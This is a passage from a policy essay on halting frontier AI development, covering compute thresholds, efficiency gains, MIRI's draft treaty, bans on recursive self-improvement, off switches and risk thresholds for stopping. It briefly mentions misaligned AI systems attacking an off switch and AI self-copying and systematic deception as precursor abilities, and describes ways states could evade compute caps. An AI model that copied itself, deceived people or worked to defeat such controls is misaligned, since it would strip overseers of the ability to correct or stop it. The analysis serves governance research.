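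Developers can also move computation out of training by letting a finished model generate many answers and choose among them, or reason for longer. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes up the difference at run time. The thresholds in his survey count none of this run-time computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. That seems right in principle, but users run this computation after release, so nobody could add it up before training. Barnett (2026) gives a partial answer in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. If a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of run-time computation, people may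 need a large cluster of chips to run it that way, and under a treaty inspectors would already be watching large clusters.

Developers can also use distillation to stay under a compute threshold. They train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability with far less computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. People usually don't count the larger model's training computation toward the smaller model's total. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model, also takes little computation, typically less than 1% of the amount used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

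Distillation is a serious problem for a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability in a few hands, but a smaller one for a rule meant to prevent that ability from existing, because distillation on its own doesn't produce abilities beyond those of the larger model. If every country respected a cap, developers could use distillation to spread what existing models can do, but they would need another method to build more capable ones.

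A developer who wants to break a cap outright could split one training run across many small clusters, each too small to require inspection. Barnett discusses several ways governments could respond. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or give that job to intelligence agencies. Any of these might work, but each would bring more people under the rule. Barnett also thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain progress for more than a few months. A drafter who set out to name one mechanism would end up naming several, and the rule would lose the simplicity that made a numerical cap attractive.

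Countries can also switch to another method when one is restricted. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, LawAI expects that China's most obvious response would be to work harder on algorithms. LawAI then considers a deal in which both countries limit the use of AI to improve algorithms while the American chip controls stay in place. China would be worse off than with no deal, because it would give up the one route by which it might catch up. LawAI proposes lifting the chip controls in exchange for the limit. Choosing which mechanism to ban is therefore a bargaining problem as well as a technical one, because a ban on one method most hurts whoever depends on it.

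### How quickly does the number go out of date?

Each year, developers find better algorithms and better training data, so they need less computation to reach a given level of capability. Suppose efficiency grows g-fold a year. After one year they need 1/g of the original computation, and after t years they need 1/gᵗ. A fixed cap permits what once took ten times the computation when gᵗ reaches 10, which happens after

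t = ln(10) / ln(g) years.

The European threshold is also ten times the cap in the draft treaty, so the formula gives the time until a developer could stay within the cap and still match a model that only just reaches the threshold today.

The result depends on g, and researchers disagree widely about its value. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar estimates, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold.

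The higher figure of 6× comes from the 2025 benchmark study, which used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains models of several sizes trained in the same way, so the study could measure how much capability rose with computation within a generation. It attributed any further rise at the frontier to better methods. The estimate depends on the generation chosen, with Llama 2 implying 4× a year and Llama 3.1 implying 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×, where 1× would mean that methods are not improving and the cap never goes out of date.

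MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest rates. It tracks the least computation anyone had used to reach each level of capability, for models from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction across levels is 16× a year. A weighted average gives 60×, but the author chose the weights by judgement and expects a rate nearer 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

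| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Years until a fixed cap permits what once took ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.3 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.6 |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute that the treaty's cap allows. An equally capable model would fit under the cap even sooner, after 15 months at the slowest of these rates and four months at the fastest.

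The treaty's technical body could lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved 6× a year, the body would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 5 × 10²¹ after three years. The sixteen H100 chips that anyone could own without monitoring would then reach the cap in three or four days instead of two years. The body would also have to reduce the permitted number of chips, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller machines in many more places. Barnett expects controls on computation to become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps improving, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

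All these estimates describe a world in which companies are racing, and a stop would slow efficiency research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to expect a large slowdown. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. The researchers trained small models with and without various innovations from those years and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations from other studies still left the total below a hundredfold at small scale. Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get bigger, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In their reconstruction, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

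If that is right, some of what looks like steady invention comes from ever larger training runs, which a cap would end. A stop would also make new methods harder to find, because many that look good in small experiments fail at scale, so developers have to test them there. Epoch calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency grew about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the tenfold decay would take almost three years.

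But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch also points out that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. A cap on computation would do less to prevent such improvements. Epoch's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, so the cap would decay in between seven months and a little over three years. The decay times in the table apply reasonably well to a country that capped only computation while research continued elsewhere. They would be longer under a global stop that also limited research, though nobody can say by how much.

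### Harmless models above the line

European governments have complained about the opposite problem, that the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher one to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Bengio also supported a revision, along with a procedure for rebutting the presumption of risk.

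People who call a threshold outdated may want it raised or lowered. A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise it as the frontier advances, or she will have too many ordinary models to examine. A treaty body that wants to keep a particular ability out of the world has to lower it as efficiency improves. That would be very hard to defend politically while familiar models well above the threshold were doing no obvious harm. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that any threshold set in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

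With a rebuttal procedure, a company whose model exceeds the European threshold could present test results and ask for relief. Under a ban, there would be no model to test, so the developer would have to show that a hypothetical system would be safe. Barnett would allow some training runs in narrow, safe domains, but monitors would need to confirm that the chips were actually doing the approved work.

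The claim about harmless work depends more than the other three on how people judge the danger. Barnett wants to restrain even harmless models if they could speed up the development of dangerous ones, and he would accept losing some useful work for that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will think the same rule sacrifices a lot of useful work for no benefit. Better measurement might reduce the number of harmless models restrained, but it wouldn't settle how many are acceptable.

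### What would a ban on recursive self-improvement forbid?

A drafter who distrusts computing limits might restrict the development process instead, as several proposals do. The *Statement on RSI 2026* calls for a common limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) until developers can do such work safely. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a speed limit on RSI as part of a deal between the United States and China. An earlier consensus statement from a meeting in Beijing, quoted by Field and colleagues, says that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval".

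These proposals may have come too late to simply ban any contribution by AI systems to AI development. Anthropic said in 2026 that its Claude models were writing most of the code it merged, and some of that code must help produce the next Claude. Such a ban would therefore forbid everyday work at the companies it was meant to slow.

The Beijing wording avoids this by calling for human approval, but an engineer can approve code she has barely read, and she would be under pressure to approve it quickly. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI systems can run whole research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process. Inspectors could check for a signature, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the signer understood the code.

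Another option is to forbid only the last stage, in which AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and act on the results unaided. This would allow today's work and target the stage closest to what people fear. But most of the interviewed researchers expected a gradual progression, from tools that speed up programmers, to systems that handle parts of a project, to systems that complete the whole cycle. A company could keep a person nominally in charge and still get most of the acceleration. Many of the researchers also expected companies to keep such systems for internal use, where outsiders would see little.

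Amodei's speed limit would require someone to measure the speed of progress, though not to sort good assistance from bad. Ho and colleagues tried something close to this. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, which might be soon enough. But when the rate hadn't changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In real data, it found that the rate had nearly doubled from about April 2024, several months before reasoning models arrived. Even when an alarm was correct, an inspector couldn't tell from it whether AI systems or human researchers had caused the acceleration.

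LawAI makes a more practical suggestion in its advice to technical staff on reporting under SB 53. Companies could disclose roughly what share of their computation goes to research that AI systems assist or direct. A regulator could cap that share, so the limit would again depend on measuring computation. People would dispute the meaning of "direct", but the company would be reporting a quantity from its own records, and auditors could compare it with the use of its chips.

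Computing limits may restrain self-improvement in another way. In models of the process, the outcome depends on how much efficiency improves when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if efficiency more than doubles, because each round of improvement then produces a larger one, and it fades if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Epoch thinks some were too low because they assumed slow efficiency growth, but that all of them could be too high because they ignore gains that depend on larger training runs. It now considers runaway improvement less likely than it once did, though far from impossible. If larger runs do matter that much, a cap on computation would slow recursive self-improvement even if no one had defined the term.

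### What computation has in its favour

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that training computation is a rough guide to danger. They argue that inspectors can count it before training starts and that the hardware is hard to hide. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips, while only a few can run it afterwards. A government that waits until the model is finished has far more machines to watch, and it can't easily confirm that every copy has been deleted.

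The chips can also be traced at present. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold. But smuggled chips may leave no records, and states may refuse to open military sites. The risk depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, so inspecting a high percentage could still leave enough for a secret training run.

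The alternatives to watching training look weaker against a determined state. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems at run time and found that companies already sell the basic technology for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a technically skilled government running the system itself. This matters for an international stop because governments are the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to cheat.

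Ansari would keep thresholds on training computation as a first screen, followed by checks on how people use the finished system. If a threshold misses a dangerous model that took little computation to train, the later checks may still catch it, whereas a stop that relies on the threshold alone would let it through. Even so, Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same chip tracking to slow or steer AI as to halt it, so they could build the tracking system now, before deciding which of these they want.

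## What does a stop that names its means look like?

The chip tracking that Barnett wants governments to build is one part of a draft treaty he published in November 2025 with three MIRI colleagues, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and Brian Abeyta. The treaty has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The four offer it as an example of what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice.

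Others had already proposed limits on computing. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for hard limits on computation in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The institute's one-sentence Statement does not specify how to stop development, although Aguirre had already suggested some means.

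Scher and colleagues go into far more detail, but they call their numbers best guesses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version for the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admits that its drafters are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

### Three limits on training

Scher and colleagues set the treaty's cap on new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP because that is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They don't expect models trained below the cap with the algorithms of that time to be dangerous, and setting it below the frontier leaves some room for algorithms to improve. They would much rather set the limit too low than too high.

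Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. No treaty could recall the downloaded copies, so this one would forbid anyone to use more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to improve an existing model. That limit looks weaker than the main one, because sixteen unmonitored H100 chips could reach it in about ten weeks, compared with two years for the main limit, and because much recent progress has come from this kind of further training.

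A developer would need permission for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. She would give officials her training code, her data and an estimate of the total computation. She could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, had each approved in writing. During training, officials could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour worried them.

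Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The treaty's technical body could allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, unless the United States or China objected.

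### Finding the chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a registered facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect almost no individuals but could affect some universities.

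Scher and colleagues set the threshold at sixteen partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. Intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 chips from its buildings and power use. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. An appendix to the draft gives a timetable.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
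|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would reach each cluster before its owner could finish a forbidden run, except at the largest sites. But the timetable doesn't match the treaty, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, including those just above sixteen chips, so a country could meet the drafters' expectations and still be in breach.

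New chips would go straight from the factory into the tracking system, and a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, assembled in one place, could complete a forbidden training run in about three hours.

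Inspectors at registered facilities would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one, so a facility could connect its chips with slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still weren't satisfied, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Security features built into the chips could eventually replace much of this, but Scher and colleagues expect developing robust versions to take another two to five years.

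### What researchers could no longer do

To slow improvements in algorithms and protect the chip controls, the treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

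Without such a ban, Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers as algorithms improved. They doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, which cut the computation needed for a given performance about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention might come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and the chip controls would then achieve little.

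The ban on research, however, is hard to apply. It covers training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", so a researcher would have to predict the result of her work to know whether it was legal. Even the most detailed plan for restricting technical means therefore depends in part on judging outcomes. A division of the technical body, with a representative from every member state, would answer researchers' questions and decide which work to prohibit and which only to monitor. This makes the rule workable but gives officials a lot of discretion over research.

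Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that seem risky. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Such a group would be the hardest to find and the least constrained by the chip controls.

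### Two governments that don't trust each other

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which governs the treaty and can act only when all its members agree. Each would also monitor the other with its own satellites and spies, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. Whistleblowers could seek asylum in other member states. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision.

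The Council would have to approve each of these inspections unanimously, so either the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A veto would look suspicious, and inspectors would still be at registered sites, but the Council could formally discipline only the other members.

The treaty ultimately relies on force against the two leading powers. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could respond on its own authority. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it could go on to sabotage or bomb the facilities. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government, and would have to stop once the threat was gone. The Council would review the attack afterwards,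 again by consensus.

Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence is essential and that clear conditions make abuse less likely. Members would also promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate for it. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed seems unlikely to keep that promise.

### Countries outside the treaty

Non-members would face the same threat of attack, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could keep making and using chips under supervision, which the drafters regard as a reason to join. A company in a non-member country could still rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad, although members could cut off that access too.

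A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are difficult to maintain, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The problem would be worse with a founding member. If the United States gave notice while the Council still had two members, China would be the only other government supervising the removal of American chips.

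### Keeping the limits current

The draft treaty has several provisions that address the criticism that numerical caps go out of date. Its ban on research should make the caps go out of date more slowly. Officials could test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what a given amount of computation can now produce, and the technical body could then propose new limits without amending the treaty. If delay would be dangerous, the body's Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research.

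An emergency change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either government could block approval. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits. It protects the written limits, but a fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The stop would therefore loosen without a vote if the two governments couldn't agree to lower the cap.

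The drafters concede that their plan may depend too much on the current way of building AI, where progress requires a lot of computation. They saw OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an early sign that this was changing. They still think the treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that this becomes less likely the longer governments wait.

They also assumed they could leave people largely free to run existing models, because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very much. That assumption already looks dated. Writing code is only part of research, but Anthropic's models now write most of the company's merged code, so governments may soon need the controls on running models that the drafters hoped to avoid. Scher and colleagues warn that checking how people use models could become much more expensive, or even impossible.

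MIRI admits that there is also no political will for the treaty, but replies that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It describes a gradual route to an agreement, in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify.

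This route is more believable than an immediate treaty, but it involves the delay the drafters warned about. While the two governments build trust, algorithms improve and chips spread, so a later treaty would need lower limits and more intrusive inspections than the one proposed now.

### Research bans, surveillance and state power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose sensitive information. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that an ideal treaty would prevent the danger, let countries check on each other, and have few drawbacks. He conceded that this treaty partly falls short of that ideal.

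The drafters say restrictions on research are controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite a 1946 American precedent that makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, including in the private sector. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The precedent is also narrower than what the treaty would require, because AI research has far more civilian uses than weapons design and many more people already know how to do it.

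The research ban could partly replace the surveillance, because governments that prevent better algorithms now may not have to monitor personal computers later. When asked how to stop everyone without putting spyware on every computer, the answer on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is "By acting soon." This is a good reply to someone who wants a stop but dislikes the research ban. It won't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is remote, since she can reject both the ban and the surveillance.

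A government that tracks chips, approves training runs and monitors researchers' jobs could misuse those powers against critics or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Six months earlier, two of the drafters had made a comparison less favourable to a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rated the risk of a bad and lasting political order, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under both a coordinated halt and continued light regulation, and high under a race led by the American government. Whether a halt would reduce the risk of authoritarianism therefore depends largely on which of these alternatives would happen without a treaty. The case for a halt is clearer on loss of control and misuse,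 which the paper rated as low risks under a halt and high risks under light regulation.

The safeguards also lack detail. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, control by several countries, and transparency. But the results of the technical body's model tests would be secret by default, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a new restriction was necessary.

### An off switch without an agreed trigger

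In their 2025 report, Barnett and Scher respond differently to the lack of political will. They ask governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Using it fully would produce a "Halt", a global moratorium that might last for decades. They want a Halt eventually, but they mainly ask that humanity keep the option.

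Supporters of an off switch would agree on the means and leave open when to use them, which is roughly the reverse of the Statement on Superintelligence. Barnett and Scher hope this will attract people who don't share their fear of extinction. An official who worries mainly about terrorists might want the power to shut down a dangerous project even if she never expected to need a moratorium. The switch could also have several levels, from stopping a single rogue system, through a pause of months or years, to a long moratorium.

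Before anyone could use the switch, however, governments would have to find the chips, monitor them and acquire legal powers to close data centres, so a critic of surveillance would have most of the same objections. The switch would also need protection from officials who might use it to seize power and from hackers, including misaligned AI systems trying to shut down their rivals.

Barnett and Scher leave the trigger to future research, asking which abilities or behaviours should activate each level, who should control the switch, and how many false alarms to accept to avoid acting too late. Leaving this open would let governments start building the switch before they agreed on the danger. But they might then have to settle the argument during an emergency, when a company or country could be close to gaining a great deal by carrying on. The draft treaty avoids that argument by imposing its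 ban at once, though it is much harder to get governments to sign.

The option would not last indefinitely either. Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms, computing spread over many sites and new national chip industries could make chips less useful as a means of control. They also ask how far capable AI could spread before an off switch became unworkable. A cautious government that built an off switch but waited for convincing evidence of danger might by then be unable to reach many of the systems it wanted to stop.

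## How can an outcome trigger a stop before it happens?

Governments with an off switch would still have to decide when to use it. They couldn't wait for the disaster, so they would need a condition that is met earlier. Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, thinks many campaigners have skipped this step. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), she criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Some of these proposals define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She argues that a ban defined this way can't be applied in time, because only extinction would show that a system was banned, and nobody would be left to enforce it.

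She wants lawmakers to forbid precursors instead, meaning the abilities that would make extinction possible, and to set an exact threshold for each. Her examples are an AI system's ability to copy itself, to acquire resources on a large scale and to deceive people systematically. She models the thresholds on nuclear treaties, which specify fixed quantities of plutonium and uranium. She also wants strict liability, so that a developer who crossed a threshold would be liable regardless of intent or care. European law already holds makers of defective products strictly liable, and American law does the same to anyone who supplies restricted software without an export licence.

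Without this work, Hernández expects a ban to end up like the EU's AI Act. The Act stops companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets them build them internally. The usual penalty is a fine, which a rich company can treat as a business expense. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives this worry some support. It concludes that enforcement comes only after harm, because most of the prohibitions it found apply to uses of AI. Only 22% of the provisions it records are in binding law.

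But a law can apply before any harm occurs without setting an exact threshold. One of Hernández's own examples is European data protection law, under which regulators can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. Whether security is adequate is a matter of judgement. Strict liability makes a developer's intentions irrelevant once someone has decided that the developer crossed a threshold, but it doesn't make the threshold exact.

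Her point about timing is also weaker when the commitment uses the word "could". An official can decide today that a model could lead to extinction, without waiting to see whether it does. But another official might examine the same model and decide the opposite, and a company's lawyers would argue their case to both.

### Replies from her readers

A reader commenting on Hernández's article pointed out that nobody knows where the danger begins, so the first definition should be broader than strictly necessary, and lawmakers can narrow it as they learn more. Waiting for an exact definition is also risky, because developers keep getting closer to the danger and their lobby may grow stronger. Hernández agreed that action can't wait for a perfect definition.

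Another reader said most of the proposals he had heard already use limits on computation or chips. She conceded that her claim was "probably too broad" and said she had been thinking of outreach and advocacy. She also praised some supporters of PauseAI, a campaign group, for telling her clearly that they want to halt development at the current level of capability.

A third reader questioned whether a slogan needs to be legally precise. Americans campaigned for a ban on "assault weapons", but the law listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. Hernández accepted that campaigns can be simple, but said that lawmakers will eventually ask for specifics and that campaigners need an answer.

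Another reader cited the same law as an example of how an exact definition can fail. He thought many of the listed features concerned a gun's appearance, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. He would rather have the leaders of the United States and China publish a long list of forbidden steps towards superintelligence and also forbid any new route not on the list. The penalty for breaking either rule would be a joint military strike. The list would tell engineers what to avoid, and the general ban would cover any new methods they invented.

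Hernández thinks this is how a ban would fail. Whatever the leaders meant, companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around the signed text. People who had worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI told her that its drafts got weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign, even though the code was voluntary. The reader answered that if a company were breeding airborne Ebola in a badly run laboratory, no government that understood the danger would let the company's lawyers win on a technicality. They disagree mostly about how frightened governments will be. A frightened government can make a vague clause work, but one that is anxious to keep its AI companies happy will probably fail to enforce even an exact clause.

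Hernández had compared AI companies to multinationals that avoid tax while staying within the letter of the law. One counterexample came from a reader in Tokyo who has worked alongside Japan's tax authority. According to this reader, Japanese officials deliberately keep the legal limits ambiguous and penalise companies that go right up to them. They publish answers to questions from corporate lawyers, but an answer doesn't protect anyone who exploits it in bad faith. Because companies can't tell exactly where the limits are, they have a reason to stay well within them.

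Hernández doubted that this would work in Europe without strict liability, and she worried that companies would move their most dangerous work abroad. The reader replied that any global treaty would need the power to catch them there. Tax officials can also examine last year's accounts and recover unpaid tax with a penalty, an advantage that an AI authority would lack. An ambiguous line does deter companies in advance, but this depends on their believing that the authority is competent and can't be bought.

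### Can a court judge what a developer meant to build?

TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) is more accepting of vague definitions. TsviBT, a blogger who claims to know "roughly nothing about policy", asks how a government could ban research that aims at systems more capable in general than humanity. The government could make it illegal to write the code for such a system, to pay someone whose job description mentions writing it, or to conspire to write it. These terms are vague, but courts already rule on things that nobody can observe directly. To convict someone of murder, a court has to decide what the killer intended and whether he reasonably believed his own life was in danger.

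Conspiracy is a better comparison than murder for answering Hernández's complaint about timing, because a murder trial comes after the death. A law based on intent can be enforced early without any technical threshold. For example, if a company hired nuclear engineers with the declared aim of blowing up a city, the authorities would presumably close it well before it tried to smuggle uranium, even if the staff had only done theoretical work on a whiteboard.

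Intent would be easy to prove at present, because several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. After a ban, they would describe the same work differently. TsviBT foresees developers claiming that they are only making a tool for scientists, and admits that the problem of definition is still "very hairy". Concealment would still hamper them, because a company has to tell investors and recruits what it is building, and researchers generally want to publish their work and feel that society approves of it. A ban based on intent would therefore slow open projects, even if a determined person could evade it. It would do much less against a secret government project. It would also miss a company that accidentally built a dangerous system while trying to make a better coding assistant, a case where strict liability would help.

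Hernández replies that society can absorb a court's mistake about a killing but not a mistake about extinction. She is clearly right about a case that ends in extinction, but courts might first hear several cases about failed attempts, and each could make the law clearer for the next developer.

### How high a risk should trigger a stop?

A government could also apply an outcome in advance by estimating how likely it is. Suppose officials have to choose between stopping a project and letting it continue, and p is the probability that continuing leads to catastrophe. F is the cost of a needless stop, such as medicines and economic growth that arrive later than they would have done. L is the loss from a missed stop, over and above what stopping would have cost. A stop turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of continuing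 is pL. Officials who want the lower expected cost should stop when

pL > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > p* = F / (F + L).

If a needless stop would cost $2 trillion and a missed one $198 trillion, p* is 2/(2 + 198), or 1%. p* depends only on the ratio between the two losses.

| Loss from a missed stop, as a multiple of the cost of a needless one (L/F) | Probability above which to stop (p*) |
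|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |
| 999,999 | One in a million |

Officials who followed the 1% rule would have to stop projects even when the risk was just above 1%, and about 99 of every 100 such stops would be needless. After each one, critics could say that nothing terrible was going to happen, and they would nearly always be right. A government that adopted the rule would have to explain this to voters beforehand, or it would have to drop the rule within the first few uses.

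The formula assumes that a stop will prevent the catastrophe. A stop may fail if rivals carry on, or if it is too short for anyone to make the technology safer. To account for this, the threshold becomes p* divided by the chance that the stop succeeds. In the example above, a stop with a 50% chance of success is justified only if the risk is at least 2%. A joint commitment by all the leading developers should be more likely to succeed than a promise by one, so it would justify stopping at a lower risk.

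A brief pause costs much less than a permanent halt, but it may also be much less likely to avert the catastrophe. If a pause of a few weeks cost $20 billion and L stayed the same, p* would fall to about 0.01%. If that pause had only a one in a hundred chance of averting the catastrophe, p* would go back up to 1%. Short pauses make most sense when officials expect to learn something during them that will change what they do next.

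People will also disagree about F and L. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will put L far higher than someone who counts only people alive today. Someone with an illness that AI might help to cure may put F very high. A limit of one in a million per year, which would be ordinary in some safety regulation, makes sense under this formula only if a missed stop is about a million times as bad as a needless one.

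### Why estimates of the risk can't settle it

Even if everyone agreed on F and L, they would still need a value for p. Suppose, for illustration, that a government's advisers give estimates from 0.1% to 10%. None of these estimates justifies stopping if a missed stop is less than nine times as bad as a needless one, and all of them do if it is more than 999 times as bad. Between those ratios, the decision depends on which adviser the government believes.

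*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives several reasons to expect wide disagreement. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a core meltdown by combining the probabilities of failures by pumps, valves and operators. This works because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings. Modellers disagree about which chains of events lead to catastrophe and how probable each step is, and they haven't settled on a method for combining the steps.

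Most current models assume that the steps of an attack are independent, and this assumption can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose an attack needs five steps to succeed, each with a 50% chance. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying skill decides all five. Two modellers could therefore agree on the chance of every step and still end up on opposite sides of a 10% limit. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related in this way, and a model with ten parameters has 45.

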